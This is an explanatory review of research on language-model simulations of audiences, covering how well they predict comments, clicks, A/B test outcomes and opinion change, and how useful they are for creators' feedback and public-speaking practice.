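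Background details also predict people's reactions less well than a persona may imply. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people rated texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. The raters' age, gender and other background details, sometimes including their attitudes, explained at most about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Comparable information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in 2012. Reacting to a video is probably more like rating a text than like voting. If so, a model that bases a retired mechanic's every remark on age and trade will produce a stereotype, even if the biography is accurate.

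Finally, most people who read or watch something never comment, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 readers are angry about an article and 900 are content. If one in ten of the angry readers comments and one in a hundred of the content ones does, they will leave ten angry comments and nine contented ones. Angry readers are 10% of the readership but write more than half of the comments. A simulation that makes every invented reader comment would make only 10% of the comments angry, even if it got each reader's opinion right. The concert simulation described earlier let its fans stay silent, but the Spanish study required every simulated user to reply.

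### What fine-tuning and richer personas repair

Fine-tuning on real comments addresses several of these causes, because the training data come from people who chose to comment, are written in the platform's style, and keep some of the hostility. Fine-tuning most reliably improves length and style. In the study by Schwager and colleagues, it corrected the length of replies in English, German and Luxembourgish. It also brought the English replies closer in meaning to the real ones, but it did little for the German replies and moved the Luxembourgish ones further away, with Llama's average distance rising from 0.579 to 0.605. The model had apparently learned the style of Luxembourgish comments without learning enough of the language to match their content. Larger models may not have this problem.

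Pagan and colleagues found that neither fine-tuning nor persona descriptions reliably made replies more human, while a few examples of a user's writing helped modestly. They also generated 20 candidates for each reply and chose either the one closest in meaning to the real reply or the one hardest to detect as machine-written. Choosing the hardest to detect moved the meaning further from the real reply, and choosing the closest in meaning did not consistently make replies harder to detect. A developer who wants lively background chatter should therefore tune a model differently from an analyst who wants to know what people will object to.

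Real past comments are a better source for richer personas than invented biographies, because they show how long, blunt and well informed a person's comments usually are. An analyst who uses them should still check whether each simulated person is partisan or rude more often than the real one, since simulations exaggerate these traits.

Planning the whole discussion can make simulated comments more realistic than improving each participant does. Tripto and colleagues assigned each model something to write about, such as a technical comparison or a community joke, based on groups of real comments under the same video. This improved the variety of subjects and brought the mix of tones closer to that of real comments. For newer videos, they had a model guess the topics instead, and the gap between simulated and human comments stayed about the same.

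Yu and colleagues built a system in which one part analyzed a real discussion and planned how a new one should branch, and another part wrote the comments. With the models GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the generated discussions passed on 58 to 100% of the twelve traits, depending on the subject, and people failed to identify the real discussion in 79% of pairs. However, the system generated up to three drafts and kept the branches that scored best on traits from the same benchmark. With a single draft, the pass rate was only 25 to 67%. The system also needs a real discussion whose structure it can copy, so it can't be used in the same way for a post nobody has discussed yet.

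These are the most recent models in any of the comparisons, and both are lighter versions built for speed and low cost. The strongest models of late 2026 do not seem to have been tested in a similar way. Better models may well help, since the older GPT-4o-mini passed on only 17 to 42% of traits with the same planning system. But size alone has not been enough so far. Mistral 24B did worse than Mistral 7B after fine-tuning, and Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model was no more human-like than the small ones.

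## Can simulated viewers predict what real viewers will do?

Most viewers never comment, so publishers usually care more about whether people click, scroll past or watch to the end than about what they write. A simulated audience could write realistic comments and still predict poorly what people will do.

What people say they would do (their stated behaviour) can differ a good deal from what records show they did (their revealed behaviour). For example, someone may complain about headlines that hide the point of the story and later click on one.

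A language model learns mostly from text, which contains many opinions about headlines but very little information about who clicked on what. When asked which headline it would click on, it therefore tends to reflect what people say about headlines rather than what they click on. Jung and An describe prompted models' answers this way. They compared the answers with real clicks but didn't survey readers, so they can't show that the models make the same mistakes as people describing their own behavior.

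### Asking a model, or training it on clicks

In the tests that Jung and An used, the news site Upworthy changed only the headline, not the picture or introduction, so any real difference in clicks came from the wording. One article ran as "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" and as "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" For every 10,000 times the site showed each headline, the first got about 120 clicks and the second about 27.

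Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, picked the Batman headline when the researchers prompted it to answer as a reader scrolling through a feed. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger commercial model, also picked it. After fine-tuning on clicks, Qwen3-8B picked the other headline. Jung and An chose this pair because both prompted models got it wrong, so it illustrates how prompting and fine-tuning can give different answers but doesn't show how often they do.

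To fine-tune the model, they showed it the headlines from one test at a time, each marked with a letter, and asked which one readers had clicked most. They adjusted the model so that the probability it gave each letter came closer to that headline's share of the combined click rates. If the Batman pair had been a training example, the targets would have been 82% for the first headline (1.20 divided by 1.47) and 18% for the second. The model therefore learned how much better one headline did as well as which one won. They trained it on about 7,500 sets of headlines from before October 2014, which took 43 minutes on one Apple computer. They then tested it on 2,892 pairs from later experiments, where guessing would be right half the time.

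| Method | Winner picked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Classifier that uses sentence vectors | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

The word-count classifier learned only which words tended to appear in winning headlines, yet it came within three points of Opus. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the clicks, beat all of the following attempts at better prompting. On 600 of the pairs, Opus reached 73.7% when it reasoned at length and took a majority of five votes, and a mixture of eight personas reached 71.0%. On the full set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 62.8% to 71.2% when each question included the ten most similar pairs from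 the training period and their winners.

A panel of simulated readers may even do worse than a single one. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared scores for Upworthy headlines from ten personas and from one generic reader, with the same total number of scores from the panel as from the single reader. According to Jung and An, the panel ranked the headlines less accurately.

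Some of the prompted models' errors came from misjudging the effect of question marks. In the real tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one (a correlation of −0.17 between having a question mark and winning). Qwen3-8B, prompted as a reader, slightly favored headlines with question marks (+0.08). Opus disfavored them, but less than real readers did (−0.07), and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B almost matched the readers (−0.18).

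Models also made worse predictions when they played a reader. Jung and An asked three models which headline they would click and, separately, which had received the higher click rate. All three were more accurate on the second question, by 2.5 to 10.3 percentage points. A prompted model will therefore probably predict viewers' behavior better if it is asked for a forecast than if it is asked to react as a viewer.

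The 86.5% figure applies only to clear cases. The researchers took the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in click rates from each experiment, and a third of the experiments had no pair with a significant difference. When the same fine-tuned model had to pick the best headline from a whole test, which had about four on average, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

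All the headlines also come from one English-language site between 2013 and 2015, when most of its readers arrived through social media. Another audience, or the same one today, might click differently. Jung and An work for a company, Sigmine, and may have a commercial interest in showing that training on audience records works. But they specified the main comparison before running it, and they reported that their own training method did not clearly beat the existing one described here (87.4% against 86.5%).

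### News, watch time and likes

Jung and An repeated the comparison for three other kinds of behaviour, using Claude Sonnet as the prompted model.

| What the model had to predict | Guessing | Sonnet, prompted | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which article in a list a reader clicked | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, given the reader's earlier clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Which of two short videos a viewer watched for longer | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
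| The same, given the viewer's earlier videos | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Whether a video got many or few likes per view, from its title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| The same, with a description of four frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

Adding the reader's past clicks improved both models' predictions of news clicks by more than nine points, while fine-tuning made little difference. On 3,000 further lists, the prompted model scored 38.6% and the fine-tuned one 38.1%. A headline test measures what most readers prefer, which a model can learn from other headlines, but predicting one person's choice from a list depends much more on that person.

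No model predicted watch time well. The models read only the captions, and whether someone keeps watching probably depends mostly on what they see and hear. The fine-tuned model also learned nothing useful from the viewer's history, although it helped Sonnet.

Fine-tuning clearly helped with predicting likes, but the fine-tuned model scored only slightly higher from titles alone (71.8%) than a simple rule that used only the length of the video (68.6%). The result with frame descriptions is stronger, and on 200 new videos the fine-tuned model was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Sonnet. Training on past behaviour should therefore help if the model's input contains what viewers were reacting to.

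### Direction, size and distribution

A simulation can correctly predict the direction of a change but get its size or its distribution across viewers wrong. Suppose a new thumbnail raises the number of people who click on a video from 20 to 22 in every 1,000. A simulation that predicts a rise from 100 to 150 has the right direction but the wrong size, because it predicts 50 extra clicks instead of two. Another simulation might get the size right but the distribution wrong, by spreading the two extra clicks evenly over all viewers when newcomers actually clicked more and regular viewers clicked less. To choose between two thumbnails, a channel needs to know only the direction. To decide whether a redesign is worth its cost, it needs to know the size, and if it depends on its regular viewers, it also needs to know the distribution.

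Early evidence suggested that simulated participants can often predict the direction of an effect. In 2024, researchers reran 45 studies from the *Journal of Marketing* with 19,447 simulated participants in place of people and reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%). A main effect is an overall difference between conditions, such as one advertisement persuading people more than another.

The simulations reproduced a smaller share of all the findings, 68% (90 of 133), because they reproduced only 6 of the 22 interaction effects. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a joke in an advertisement works on young people but not on older ones. The simulations were therefore much better at identifying which advertisement works best overall than at identifying which viewers it works on. The models may also have been trained on some of the original papers, which could have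 helped them reproduce those findings but would not help them predict responses to a new advertisement.

Online companies can use a stricter standard because they run thousands of A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the winners of 40 past tests of marketing designs on a shopping site. A model wrote 935 personas from anonymised browsing and purchase records. Each simulated shopper saw pictures of both designs, explained its view and rated each design from 1 to 10. The design with the higher average rating was the predicted winner. The predictions were right for 15 of the 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of the 20 that measured subscriptions.

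That is better than guessing, and the personas seem to have helped. With a single request and no persona, the model was right 45% of the time for clicks and 65% for subscriptions. Personas made from public shopping records did about as well as those made from the site's own records, so a smaller company could try the method.

But Benomar and colleagues left out more than half of the original tests because the real outcomes were unclear, and they chose the best of four ways of asking after seeing how each performed on the same tests. Accuracy depended on the way of asking, falling to 40% for clicks and 45% for subscriptions when each simulated shopper rated one design at a time. With the larger Claude Opus model, the chosen way of asking was 60% accurate over all 40 tests, while asking which design the shopper preferred was 75% accurate. A team predicting a new test would not know in advance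 which combination of model and way of asking to trust.

The better format also differs from an A/B test in that the simulated shoppers compared two designs, while each real shopper sees only one and decides whether to click.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, kept inconclusive tests in their sample. Like Benomar and colleagues, they work at Amazon. They simulated 67 marketing comparisons with 1,000 artificial customers each, every one matched to a real person from the original test. The simulation got the direction right 70% of the time, but they do not regard this as clear evidence that it can predict anything.

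Most of the designs had small effects, so chance alone could decide which one came out ahead. Hut and Masoero estimate that if the company repeated one of its own tests, the second result would agree with the first only 69% of the time. Someone who always predicted that the new design would win would be right 57% of the time. A score of 70% is therefore near the top of a narrow range. Their simulation also tended to predict success, which made some of its answers correct because most of the designs had succeeded. When they sorted the outcomes into launch, reject and undecided, the simulation agreed with the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

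The predicted effects were much too large. The average error was several times the typical real effect, because simulated customers reacted more decisively to small changes than real ones do. To correct this, Hut and Masoero simulated the period before each test, when they already knew what the real customers had done, and worked out how much to scale the simulated responses down. On the 16 tests where they tried it, the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. But the real effects were so small that almost any correction that shrank the forecasts towards zero would have greatly reduced the error. The correction would not necessarily improve the choice between two designs.

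*SimGym* (Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result: simulated shoppers that browse an online shop themselves "can reliably predict A/B test outcomes" on a platform that serves millions of merchants. Jung and An cite a broader review of over 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about sizes and distributions. They also cite an analysis in which raw model answers recovered only 39% of the effect in Upworthy's data. Simulated effects can therefore be too small as well, so halving all of them would not be a safe rule.

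### Predicting a change of mind

Viewers may also change their opinion of a video after reading the comments under it. Simulations of social media often repeat this step many times, with each simulated user reading messages, revising an opinion and writing something new. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested the step on its own in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*.

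Researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each topic, participants then read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models each simulated every participant. Each model received the person's background, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first answer, then read the same three comments.

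On average, the second answers from five of the six models were not significantly too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If one person moves from neutral to agreement and another from neutral to disagreement, a simulation that swaps the two is wrong about both people but still gets the average right. The typical error for an individual ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3, which is large on a scale with only four steps from end to end.

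The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people did, but their shifts tended to be smaller. The models put too many people in the neutral position and generally too few at the extremes. A video-maker who relied on them would expect mild movement across the whole audience and might miss the few viewers whom a comment had completely won over.

The comments that people found convincing had almost no relationship to those that their simulated copies found convincing. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, the models scored between −0.04 and 0.02. Real people often disagreed about which comment was best, so no model could have predicted every ranking from general quality alone. The simulated people agreed with one another much more than the real ones did. This homogenisation in judgement occurred even though each persona described a different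 person.

The most useful information was the person's first answer. When Pohl and colleagues withheld it and had the models guess it from the rest of the persona, all six got the distribution of first answers wrong and then failed to predict the second answers too. Leaving out age, education, personality and similar details had no consistent effect in the three models tested this way. So to predict how an audience will react to an argument, it seems more important to ask some real people what they already think than to write detailed biographies.

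This also limits simulations that run for many rounds. The first round may start with real opinions, but the second starts with the simulation's own output, which is already too neutral. Pohl and colleagues call the likely build-up of errors "simulation drift". They tested only one round, so they did not measure how quickly errors would build up.

### Three months on a video app

An app can record months of a person's behavior, more than the single response a survey shows. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from the records of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where some of the researchers work. The records cover September to November 2025 and contain 2.12 million interactions, including watching, liking, searching, buying and talking to customer service. A model reads part of a user's history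 and predicts what that user did next.

The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100 overall. Three people who tried a sample of the same tasks averaged 56.11, so the tasks are hard even for people, but the models had room to improve. Both the best model and the records are about a year old, and newer models may do better.

The long records matter because people's actions often depend on events from days earlier. In one case, someone searched for the electronics brand Xiaomi, came across it in several parts of the app and bought something 12 days later. Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar decisions, and over 60% depended on something from more than three days earlier. A user's own history raised Qwen3-235B's score on yes-or-no actions from 0.12 to 0.26, while another user's history was no better than none. But longer extracts did not reliably help,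 so the models evidently had trouble finding the relevant events.

The simulated users were much too active. Real users responded positively, for example with a like or a purchase, less than 10% of the time, and the models greatly overestimated this rate. The models also made customers who contacted customer service too polite. A platform would therefore learn little from these simulated users about why people leave.

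The simulated users were also too alike. Chen and colleagues divided how much each person's behaviour varied over time by how much it differed from other people's. The ratio was 0.29 for real users, so individuals were easy to tell apart. It was 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated users, so two simulated people differed little more than one simulated person did from day to day.

### Simulating a live stream

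A viewer's mood can change within minutes during a live stream. *LiveSim* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to capture these changes using records of 1,963 viewers from a major streaming platform. Its program first writes a description of each viewer from their history, then predicts their actions at sampled moments in past streams. When a prediction is wrong, the program adds a rule about what might have changed the viewer's mind. It tests these rules, drops the ones that make predictions worse, and repeats the process three times.

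In one example, a viewer was first described as sceptical, so the simulation predicted that he would ignore a stream about investments. In reality, he heard other viewers talk about their gains, became interested, posted a comment and eventually followed the streamer. With added rules about how such signals affected him, the simulation reproduced this sequence.

Overall, the rules raised the share of exactly correct next actions only from 50.7% to 51.9%, but they reduced the distance between the predicted and real mixes of actions by 43%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 54.4% of the actions exactly right, but its mix was far less accurate because it predicted generic comments for all sorts of reactions, the same trade-off as with the man who often writes about politics.

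In these tests, the program returned to the real record after each prediction, so one mistake could not cause another. Xu and colleagues then let whole simulated streams run freely and added accomplices who praised the streamer. The share of ordinary viewers who took a risky step, such as following or privately messaging the streamer, rose from 20.6% with no accomplices to 57.0% at an accomplice ratio of 0.4. Standard warnings did not make viewers safer, but warnings adapted to each simulated viewer's current trust and interest cut the rate from 18.2% to 8.6%.

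These are interesting hypotheses, but the team only checked predictions of single steps against records, not predictions of what happens when someone adds accomplices or warnings to a stream. About 86% of the test records came from fraudulent streams, so the results may not apply to ordinary concerts or gaming channels.

### When a new version creates a new viewer

A simulation that reproduces past behaviour well can still fail when someone changes what the audience sees. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, explains why.

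They describe a test of two simulated health coaches in which the persona specifies only that the user is a 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms, so the model may treat the man as a serious athlete to keep the conversation plausible. The other coach speaks more generally, and the model may treat him as someone who rarely exercises. The two coaches would then be talking to different kinds of user, even though the persona is the same.

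This can produce a false result. Suppose athletes are hard to please and rate any coach 3 out of 5, while casual exercisers rate any coach 5. Neither coach is better than the other.

| | Technical coach | Plain-spoken coach |
|---|---|---|
| Real experiment: share of athletes | 50% | 50% |
| Real experiment: average rating | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Simulation: share of athletes | 80% | 20% |
| Simulation: average rating | 3.4 | 4.6 |

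In a real experiment, random assignment gives each coach the same mix of men, so the averages are equal. In the simulation, the plain-spoken coach appears to win by 1.2 points, but only because that coach got more of the men who are easy to please. The same process could hide a real difference. Adding simulated men would make the false result look more certain.

In symbols, the average rating of a coach in a real experiment is

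Σ P(type of man) × (that type's rating of the coach).

The simulation replaces P(type of man) with P(type of man, given the coach), so the mix of simulated men can change with the coach. Statisticians call this confounding, a familiar problem in observational studies, where people choose what to read or watch. Models learn from text about a world in which athletes seek out technical advice, so they infer that a man watching technical advice is more likely to be an athlete.

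Lin and colleagues detect the problem by asking the simulated people about traits the experiment should not change, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers depend on which version they saw, the model is simulating different people in each condition. In the example, the answer to whether the man is an athlete would be yes 80% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other, a total variation distance of 0.6.

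The simulated people's descriptions of themselves shifted in most of the models tested. This happened in a political survey, where each simulated person first read one of two leading statements, and in conversations with an assistant that praised or criticized a book or film. In the film conversations, the descriptions shifted very little in two of the smaller and older models, perhaps because those models infer less from context. If so, better models could make this particular problem worse.

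The remedy is to add the missing details to the persona and keep them the same in both conditions, so that the man is an athlete with both coaches or with neither. The details have to be relevant. Adding region, income, education and marital status to the survey personas at first increased the shift in several models, while adding answers to questions about the subject of the experiment usually reduced it. As Lin and colleagues added details, the estimated effects changed and then stabilized. But no human group went through the same comparisons, so they can't tell whether the final estimates were correct.

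Benomar and colleagues showed one simulated shopper both designs in the same prompt, which makes the model less likely to generate a different shopper for each. This may be one reason side-by-side ratings worked better. Fine-tuning on randomised tests should also help, because random assignment gave each Upworthy headline a similar mix of readers. Ordinary platform logs lack this randomisation. If a platform shows technical fitness videos mainly to athletes, the predictions of a model trained on its records could easily reflect athletes' tastes rather than the effect of the videos.

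## Are simulated audiences useful for practice and revision?

A rehearsal audience can be useful without reacting as the public would, as long as it improves the work or calms the performer. Some people already use simulated audiences this way. One SocialAI user, for example, tried out draft tweets on the app's simulated followers.

A before-and-after comparison would not show whether the simulated audience helped. Suppose that 80 people each write a short speech, and a researcher randomly assigns 20 people to each row of the table below. Judges who don't know which group each person was in then score the final speeches out of 100. The figures are invented.

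| What the writers do after the first draft | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Revise alone for half an hour | 68 |
| Revise for half an hour with simulated comments | 71 |
| Revise for half an hour with comments from people | 74 |

The speeches revised with simulated comments score 11 points higher than the first drafts. But eight of those points come from spending another half-hour on the speech, so the comments add three, half as much as comments from people. To test whether practice calms speakers, the researcher could use similar groups and measure how nervous speakers are when they later face a real audience.

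### From a video to thirty comments

Most viewer comments arrive after a video is out, when it is too late to change it, and beginners may get hardly any. *SimTube* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a system that generates comments before publication.

The system first turns the video into text. A speech recogniser transcribes the sound. A vision-language model captions each second of the video, using four successive frames joined into one image and the words spoken at that point. One caption for a gaming video described a player filling a blue bucket from a pit of lava. A language model then condenses the captions and transcript into a summary and a few keywords.

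Next, the system chooses its viewers from a public collection of more than 8,000 short personas. It converts the keywords and personas into vectors and keeps the 30 personas closest to the keywords, because irrelevant ones produced poor comments in early tests. A language model writes each comment from a persona, the summary, the title and description, and some real YouTube comments as examples of style. About 70% of the 30 comments stand alone, and the rest are replies from other personas. The video's maker can answer any comment and get a response in about ten seconds, or describe a new viewer and ask for that viewer's opinion.

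This design limits the feedback. The simulated viewers never see the video, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the system ignores visual effects, sound quality and editing, which are among the easiest things to change in a rough cut. Choosing personas by similarity also fills the audience with people who already like the subject. They may have good suggestions, but they can't tell a maker where a casual viewer would get bored. The matching can also lead to off-topic comments. One persona liked new technology but also wished to be good at playing the stock market, and its comment on a phone review drifted into the prospects for technology shares.

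### Scoring higher than real comments

Hung and colleagues hired 25 people to rate comments on eight YouTube videos, using a scale of 1 to 7. The raters first had to pass a quiz to show that they had watched the video. The comments came from the full system, a version without personas, and real viewers.

| Average | Simulated, with personas | Simulated, without personas | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
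| Relevance | 5.25 | 5.31 | 4.30 |
| Believability | 5.29 | 5.18 | 4.40 |
| Helpfulness | 5.21 | 4.72 | 4.19 |
| Length in characters | 233 | 98 | 108 |

Comments from the full system scored significantly higher than real ones on all three ratings, while simulated comments made without personas did so only on relevance and believability. The two simulated sets did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not show that personas helped.

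Real people wrote the comments that scored lowest for believability, so this rating can't measure how closely a comment resembles real ones. Raters seem to have favored sensible, on-topic comments. One video showed people sending garlic bread to the edge of space and then eating it. A real viewer's joke that aliens hate us because we offer them garlic bread and then take it back scored 3.86 for believability and 3.5 for helpfulness. A simulated viewer's comment questioning the environmental impact of such stunts scored 4.89 and 5.54.

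Length may explain part of the advantage, because a longer comment can contain more advice. In a larger collection that Hung and colleagues analysed by computer, comments from the full system averaged 286 characters and real ones 86. Simulated comments without personas were slightly shorter than real ones but still scored higher on relevance and believability, so length can't explain the whole advantage. But on helpfulness, the rating that matters most for revision, only the full system's much longer comments scored significantly higher than real ones.

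The choice of real comments also favoured the simulation. Hung and colleagues drew them from the 1,000 most popular under each video, to avoid offensive remarks. They note that popular comments are often brief and that some contain only praise. Viewers also post them largely for one another, whereas the system was designed to help the video's maker. A fairer comparison would use comments from test viewers asked how to improve a draft.

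In the computer analysis, simulated comments also varied more in wording than real ones but less in meaning. Thirty simulated comments may therefore contain only a handful of separate suggestions. The raters who judged whether a comment looked helpful had not made the video and did not have to revise it.

### What video-makers did with the comments

Hung and colleagues also asked eight experienced video-makers to try the system on their own finished or half-finished videos. Most liked it. One compared the comments to "having more friends to share my new video clips with". A simulated viewer suggested that an airline reviewer try a full-service airline, and when the reviewer asked it to say more, the reply gave him or her an idea for a comparison video. Someone editing a street interview about student life explored time management after the comments raised it.

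A YouTuber with more than 460,000 subscribers appreciated getting opposing views without the cruelty of some real comments, but still preferred feedback from friends and human viewers. Three of the eight participants found the comments written with personas engaging and relevant, while three found them unrealistic or unnecessary. Several of the benefits were ideas for future videos, which is plausible because the system had information about what a video covers but not how it is edited. The sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, and nobody tested whether the videos did better as a result.

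SimTube's personas come from a general collection. *Proxona* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds personas from the comments on a creator's own channel. The system summarises each video and its comments, then looks for ways the channel's viewers differ. For a gardening channel, these might include expertise (with values such as novice and master) and available space (such as a balcony or a backyard). A language model assigns these values to about 200 of the longest comments, an algorithm groups similar comments, and the model writes one persona for each group. The creator can chat with the personas, or highlight part of a draft and ask one for an opinion or a suggestion.

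Eleven Korean YouTubers planned a video with their usual tools and then another with Proxona. They rated the completeness of their plans at 73 out of 100 with their usual tools and 87 with Proxona. Their confidence in their decisions was also higher with Proxona, at 5.82 out of 7 compared with 4.55. One said of the personas, "I felt like I could finally picture who my viewers were."

But they spent about 15 minutes on the task with their usual tools and the full 30 minutes allowed with Proxona, so the extra time could explain the higher ratings. Practice could also explain them, because everyone used Proxona second, after doing the task once. Choi and colleagues chose this order so that ideas from Proxona would not influence the first plan. No viewer or independent judge compared the plans, so the study measured how satisfied the creators were with them.

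The personas raised points that the creators had missed. An electronics reviewer met a persona who cared about environmental impact, and decided to say more about sustainability. A creator who makes videos about living alone had been cutting out her everyday mistakes, but planned to leave more of them in after a persona asked to see them.

Other creators treated the personas' reactions as predictions of how real viewers would respond. One asked, "Will you watch my Vlog?" and another abandoned an idea because the personas disliked it. Choi and colleagues had told participants that the personas did not represent real viewers, and they warn against using the system to predict views. Another reason for caution is that the longest comments may not come from typical viewers. Two creators also found it tiring to try to please every persona.

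Proxona's approach needs an established channel, and Choi and colleagues recruited only creators with more than 400 comments. The beginners whom Hung and colleagues wanted to help would not have enough comments. Nobody seems to have tested whether personas built from a channel's own comments lead to better videos than general personas do.

### Showing the revised work to real viewers

*Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a finished work. Its system generates a film from a written script and shows the images or clips to simulated viewers. Some of these viewers have personas based on 30 comments by a real YouTube user, and others are modelled on professional film reviews. A language model sorts their complaints by urgency and how many viewers made them. The film-maker decides what to change, and the system then rewrites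 its instructions and generates new images.

A team of high-school students used it to make a ten-minute film about an AI assistant that takes control of humanity. At a local school, 20 students, teachers and parents rated an unrevised version 2.4 out of 5 and the revised version 4.1.

The difference is large, and the ratings came from real viewers of a finished film. But it includes the effect of revision itself as well as that of the simulated comments. Video generators often make mistakes on the first attempt, so the students would probably have improved the film just by looking through the images and regenerating the bad ones. They also made the main creative decisions themselves. A third version, revised for just as long without simulated viewers, would have shown what the comments added.

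The simulated viewers identified real faults. One of their criticisms of a one-minute film about a man travelling to an interview was that nobody uses a phone's torch to read a map in a brightly lit underground station. Savytski and colleagues found that the system was better at spotting faults than at removing them, and that new versions often introduced new faults.

People's own sense of improvement is a poor substitute for such a screening. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes a system that lets researchers practise interviews before they meet real participants. Users revised their interview plans afterwards, but what they thought had changed only partly matched what they had revised. The team recorded which aspects each revision addressed, but not whether it improved the plan. The creators who rated their own Proxona plans may have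 been similarly unsure of what had improved.

### Feeling calmer during practice

A speaker may need to improve as much as the text of the speech. *How gender shapes public speaking in virtual reality* distinguishes between using virtual audiences in therapy to reduce anxiety and in training to improve performance. Someone can become calmer without speaking better, and someone who is calm in a headset may still be anxious in a lecture hall.

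Language learners face a similar problem in groups, where they have to follow several people and find a moment to speak. *CONVERSAR* (Bendarkawi, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) used a headset to place two cartoon-like characters in the learner's real surroundings. The characters speak Spanish aloud, with captions, and talk to each other as well as to the learner. If the learner doesn't answer a question within about three seconds, the other character does. The learner can interrupt at any time by holding down a button, and a separate request to GPT-4o then selects which character replies.

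Ten university students talked with the characters about books for ten minutes. They reported less anxiety than they remembered feeling in group conversations with people. One was "more open to making a mistake", and another liked being able to let a question pass. A third thought learners might take more risks because there was "no social backlash".

These advantages may not carry over to conversations with people, who can lose patience or laugh at a mistake. The speech recogniser also sometimes corrected a learner's unclear pronunciation or wrong verb tense before the characters received the sentence, so they could reply smoothly to something that might have confused a real listener. Early testers did find the corrections useful for noticing their errors. Bendarkawi and colleagues did not test whether the students later spoke more, or better, in a human group, and the comparison with such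 groups relied on memory.

Other small studies of practice also mainly measured how people felt about it. Jim, Yap and colleagues (2025), in *Speak with Confidence*, let five people place motionless figures around a room on a phone or tablet screen. All five thought the app could build confidence in public speaking, but the task that included reciting something took an average of only 14 seconds. Hettiarachchi, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI-Supported Evidence-Based Learning for Public Speaking Skill Development*, had seven students practise a speech at least three times with an AI coach, which gave feedback and model speeches but did not simulate an audience. Their anxiety scores fell by 15 to 34%. The study had no control group, so the fall could have come from the repeated practice. Because anxiety fell without a simulated audience, a similar fall with one would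 not prove that the audience was responsible.

*Designing and evaluating LLM-driven coaching agents for VR public speaking practice* (Chang, Che and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did include a control group. In it, 120 people gave two speeches to three virtual judges. Between the speeches, the judges gave half of the participants advice that a language model had written using a transcript of the first speech and a record of eye contact. The model had to begin by acknowledging the speaker's nerves, mention strengths before weaknesses, suggest only one or two changes and finish with a short exercise. The control group received general feedback and the same amount of attention.

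Self-reported anxiety fell more in the group that received the personal advice. It was still lower than in the other group a week and a month later, when participants spoke in the same virtual room without coaching. Since both groups practised in front of judges, the difference probably comes from the advice, though the experiment can't show which part mattered. Nobody outside the study rated the speeches, and Chang and colleagues say the results are not evidence of better performance or of less anxiety in real settings.

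### Facing a real audience afterwards

Kroczek and Mühlberger (2023), in *Public speaking training in front of a supportive audience in Virtual Reality*, randomly assigned 73 psychology students to practise the first ten minutes of a seminar presentation in one of three virtual lecture halls. In one, 16 listeners smiled, looked at the speaker and sometimes nodded. In another, the listeners yawned, looked away or stared at their phones. The third was empty. Within a week, each student gave the full presentation to a real class over Zoom, and instructors who didn't know how the student had practised rated it.

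The instructors rated students who had practised with friendly listeners as significantly more confident than those who had practised with bored ones, a large difference of 0.84 standard deviations. A virtual audience's behaviour can therefore affect a real talk days later. However, the instructors' ratings of rhetorical quality did not differ significantly between the groups.

The comparison with the empty hall matters more to someone deciding whether to use a simulated audience at all. Students who practised with friendly listeners scored 0.55 standard deviations higher for confidence than those who practised in the empty hall, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 24 people in each group, a study would miss a real difference of that size roughly half the time. So the friendly audience may have helped, or the bored one may have done some harm, and it would take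 a larger study to tell.

Comfort during practice is a poor measure of success. On average across the three groups, the students' anxiety fell after the virtual session, then rose again for the real talk to about where it had started. A researcher who stopped measuring after the virtual session would have missed that rise. The type of audience made no significant difference. Practice may still have helped, but because every student practised, we can't tell whether their anxiety would have risen higher without it.

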